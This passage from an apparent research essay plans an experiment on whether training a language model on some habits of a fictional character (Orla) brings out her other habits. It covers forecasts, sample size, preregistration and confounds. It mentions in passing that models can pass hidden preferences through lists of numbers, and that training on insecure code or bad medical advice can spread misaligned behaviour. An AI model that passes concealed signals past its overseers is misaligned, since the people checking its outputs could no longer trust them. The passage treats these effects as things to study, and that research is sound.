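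For ferries, the persona forecast adds $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ to the total. For proverbs it adds 0.64, because it gave that habit only a 20% chance. (A forecaster who believed in a single badness feature and gave every habit a 5% chance would score about 0.45.)

The forecast based on shared documents does slightly better than the persona forecast, so this run gives no reason to think that the model adopted Orla's character. Both forecasts do much better than the base rate, so a team that tested only the persona forecast would report a success.

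The researchers can work out beforehand whether two forecasts differ enough to be worth comparing. If the probabilities $p_i$ are correct and a rival gives $q_i$, the expected gap between their Brier scores is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

The persona and shared-document forecasts differ by about 0.057, and 94% of that difference comes from Piet's two habits. Without Piet, the experiment could hardly separate the two explanations.

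### Seeds and sample size

About 17 runs would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level if the persona forecasts were correct, and about 25 would be needed if the shared-document forecasts were. These figures assume that the habits rise or fall independently. They may not, so 30 runs would be safer, each with new bundles and new random seeds for both stages.

Collecting more answers from each model would not make up for having fewer runs. Nadaf counts prompts instead of answers when testing for significance, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Here, all the answers in a run depend on how one model learned its bundles, so the test should count runs.

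The runs should also start from more than one pretrained model. Chang and colleagues identified the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates for each model they tested. The top template was the same in 67% of model pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in just 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Dividing the 30 runs among three separately pretrained models would reveal a result that depended on just one of them, although three models are too few to measure the variation between models precisely.

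### Recording failed predictions

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) shows how to keep a record of predictions that includes the failures. Li and Sreedhar studied a small language model that learns to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", then loses this rule later in the same training run. They committed their predictions and thresholds to version control before reading the data, and added later changes as dated amendments.

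Of their 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They counted one as a failure although it missed by only 0.008. For each of seven groups of predictions, they had named in advance a result that would falsify the main claim, and two of those results occurred. In one case, they had expected adding evidence for the lost rule to bring it back, but no run showed a valid recovery.

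A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or the intervention fails a check that the researchers set beforehand. In one experiment, Li and Sreedhar edited the training data to weaken the rule, and the model lost it in all three runs, as predicted. But the edit had also damaged unrelated skills in two of the runs, so they didn't count the success. Researchers have to write the checks first because otherwise they could label only the results they dislike as unscoreable.

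They also kept on record a failed theory, which predicted that rules with more support in the training text would survive better. Among the models trained on web text, the correlation was 0.8 in one group and −0.5 in two others. They later discovered that their counting program had missed every girl's name in one category of the web text. That error might have excused the failure, and a simpler count fit the results better, but they left the prediction marked as failed and described the new count as unconfirmed. They have trained models with three more seeds and not yet looked at the results, so that they can test revised predictions on fresh data.

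The trait-bundle test would need the same categories. If a model never learned who Orla was, its run would be unscoreable. If it knew her well but its use of her habits increased no more than its use of Piet's, the persona prediction would have failed, and proposing a different character afterward would not change that result.

### What could still go wrong

Even if only Orla's habits became more common, the model might not be simulating her. It could have learned to associate clocks with her name, and her name with ferries. Imran and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in their own results. GPT-4o may have worked out which behaviour it was showing and then recalled whose behaviour that was, or the name and the description may lie close together inside the model. They suggest asking questions that the model should not be able to answer from closeness alone, such as which chatbot would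 not have written the replies, or whether the model is named after an amphibian.

The bundle test would separate the accounts better if one of the habits depended on the situation. Suppose Orla recommends ferries only to travellers with time to spare. A model that had learned only a simple link between clocks and ferries would recommend ferries to everyone, while a model playing Orla would not recommend them to a traveller in a hurry.

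Weak learning in the first stage could hide a real effect. This may be why naming Alice limited capitals less than naming Bob limited Spanish in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. Anyone running the bundle test would therefore have to check each habit separately before the second stage, for example by requiring that a model told to be Orla show it at least 60% of the time.

The model may also forget the characters during the second stage. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl most often after two rounds of training on the habit, but by the sixth round it did so less often than before the first. A test only at the end could miss an earlier effect. The researchers should measure the habits at several points and state beforehand which measurement will decide the result.

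The second-stage replies could also carry hidden information. Models can pass on preferences through lists of numbers, so a model that has read about Orla should not write the replies.

Cost is also a difficulty. Thirty runs are much cheaper with small models, and sets of models that differ only in their pretraining seed are easiest to find at small sizes. Chang and colleagues used a public collection of models with a billion parameters. But GPT-4o mini failed where GPT-4o succeeded, so a negative result in a small model might only mean that the model was too small. Positive results may not carry over to larger models either. The loss of the pronoun rule that Li and Sreedhar studied also occurs in small public models, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more.

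Finally, a few thousand documents may not train a model on Orla as thoroughly as pretraining does on other characters. If the test failed, a defender could reasonably ask for another that included the characters in pretraining from the start, as in Minder's experiments with comments in the pretraining text. If it succeeded, it would show that training on one trait can bring out a known character's other traits, but not that training on insecure code or bad medical advice works the same way.
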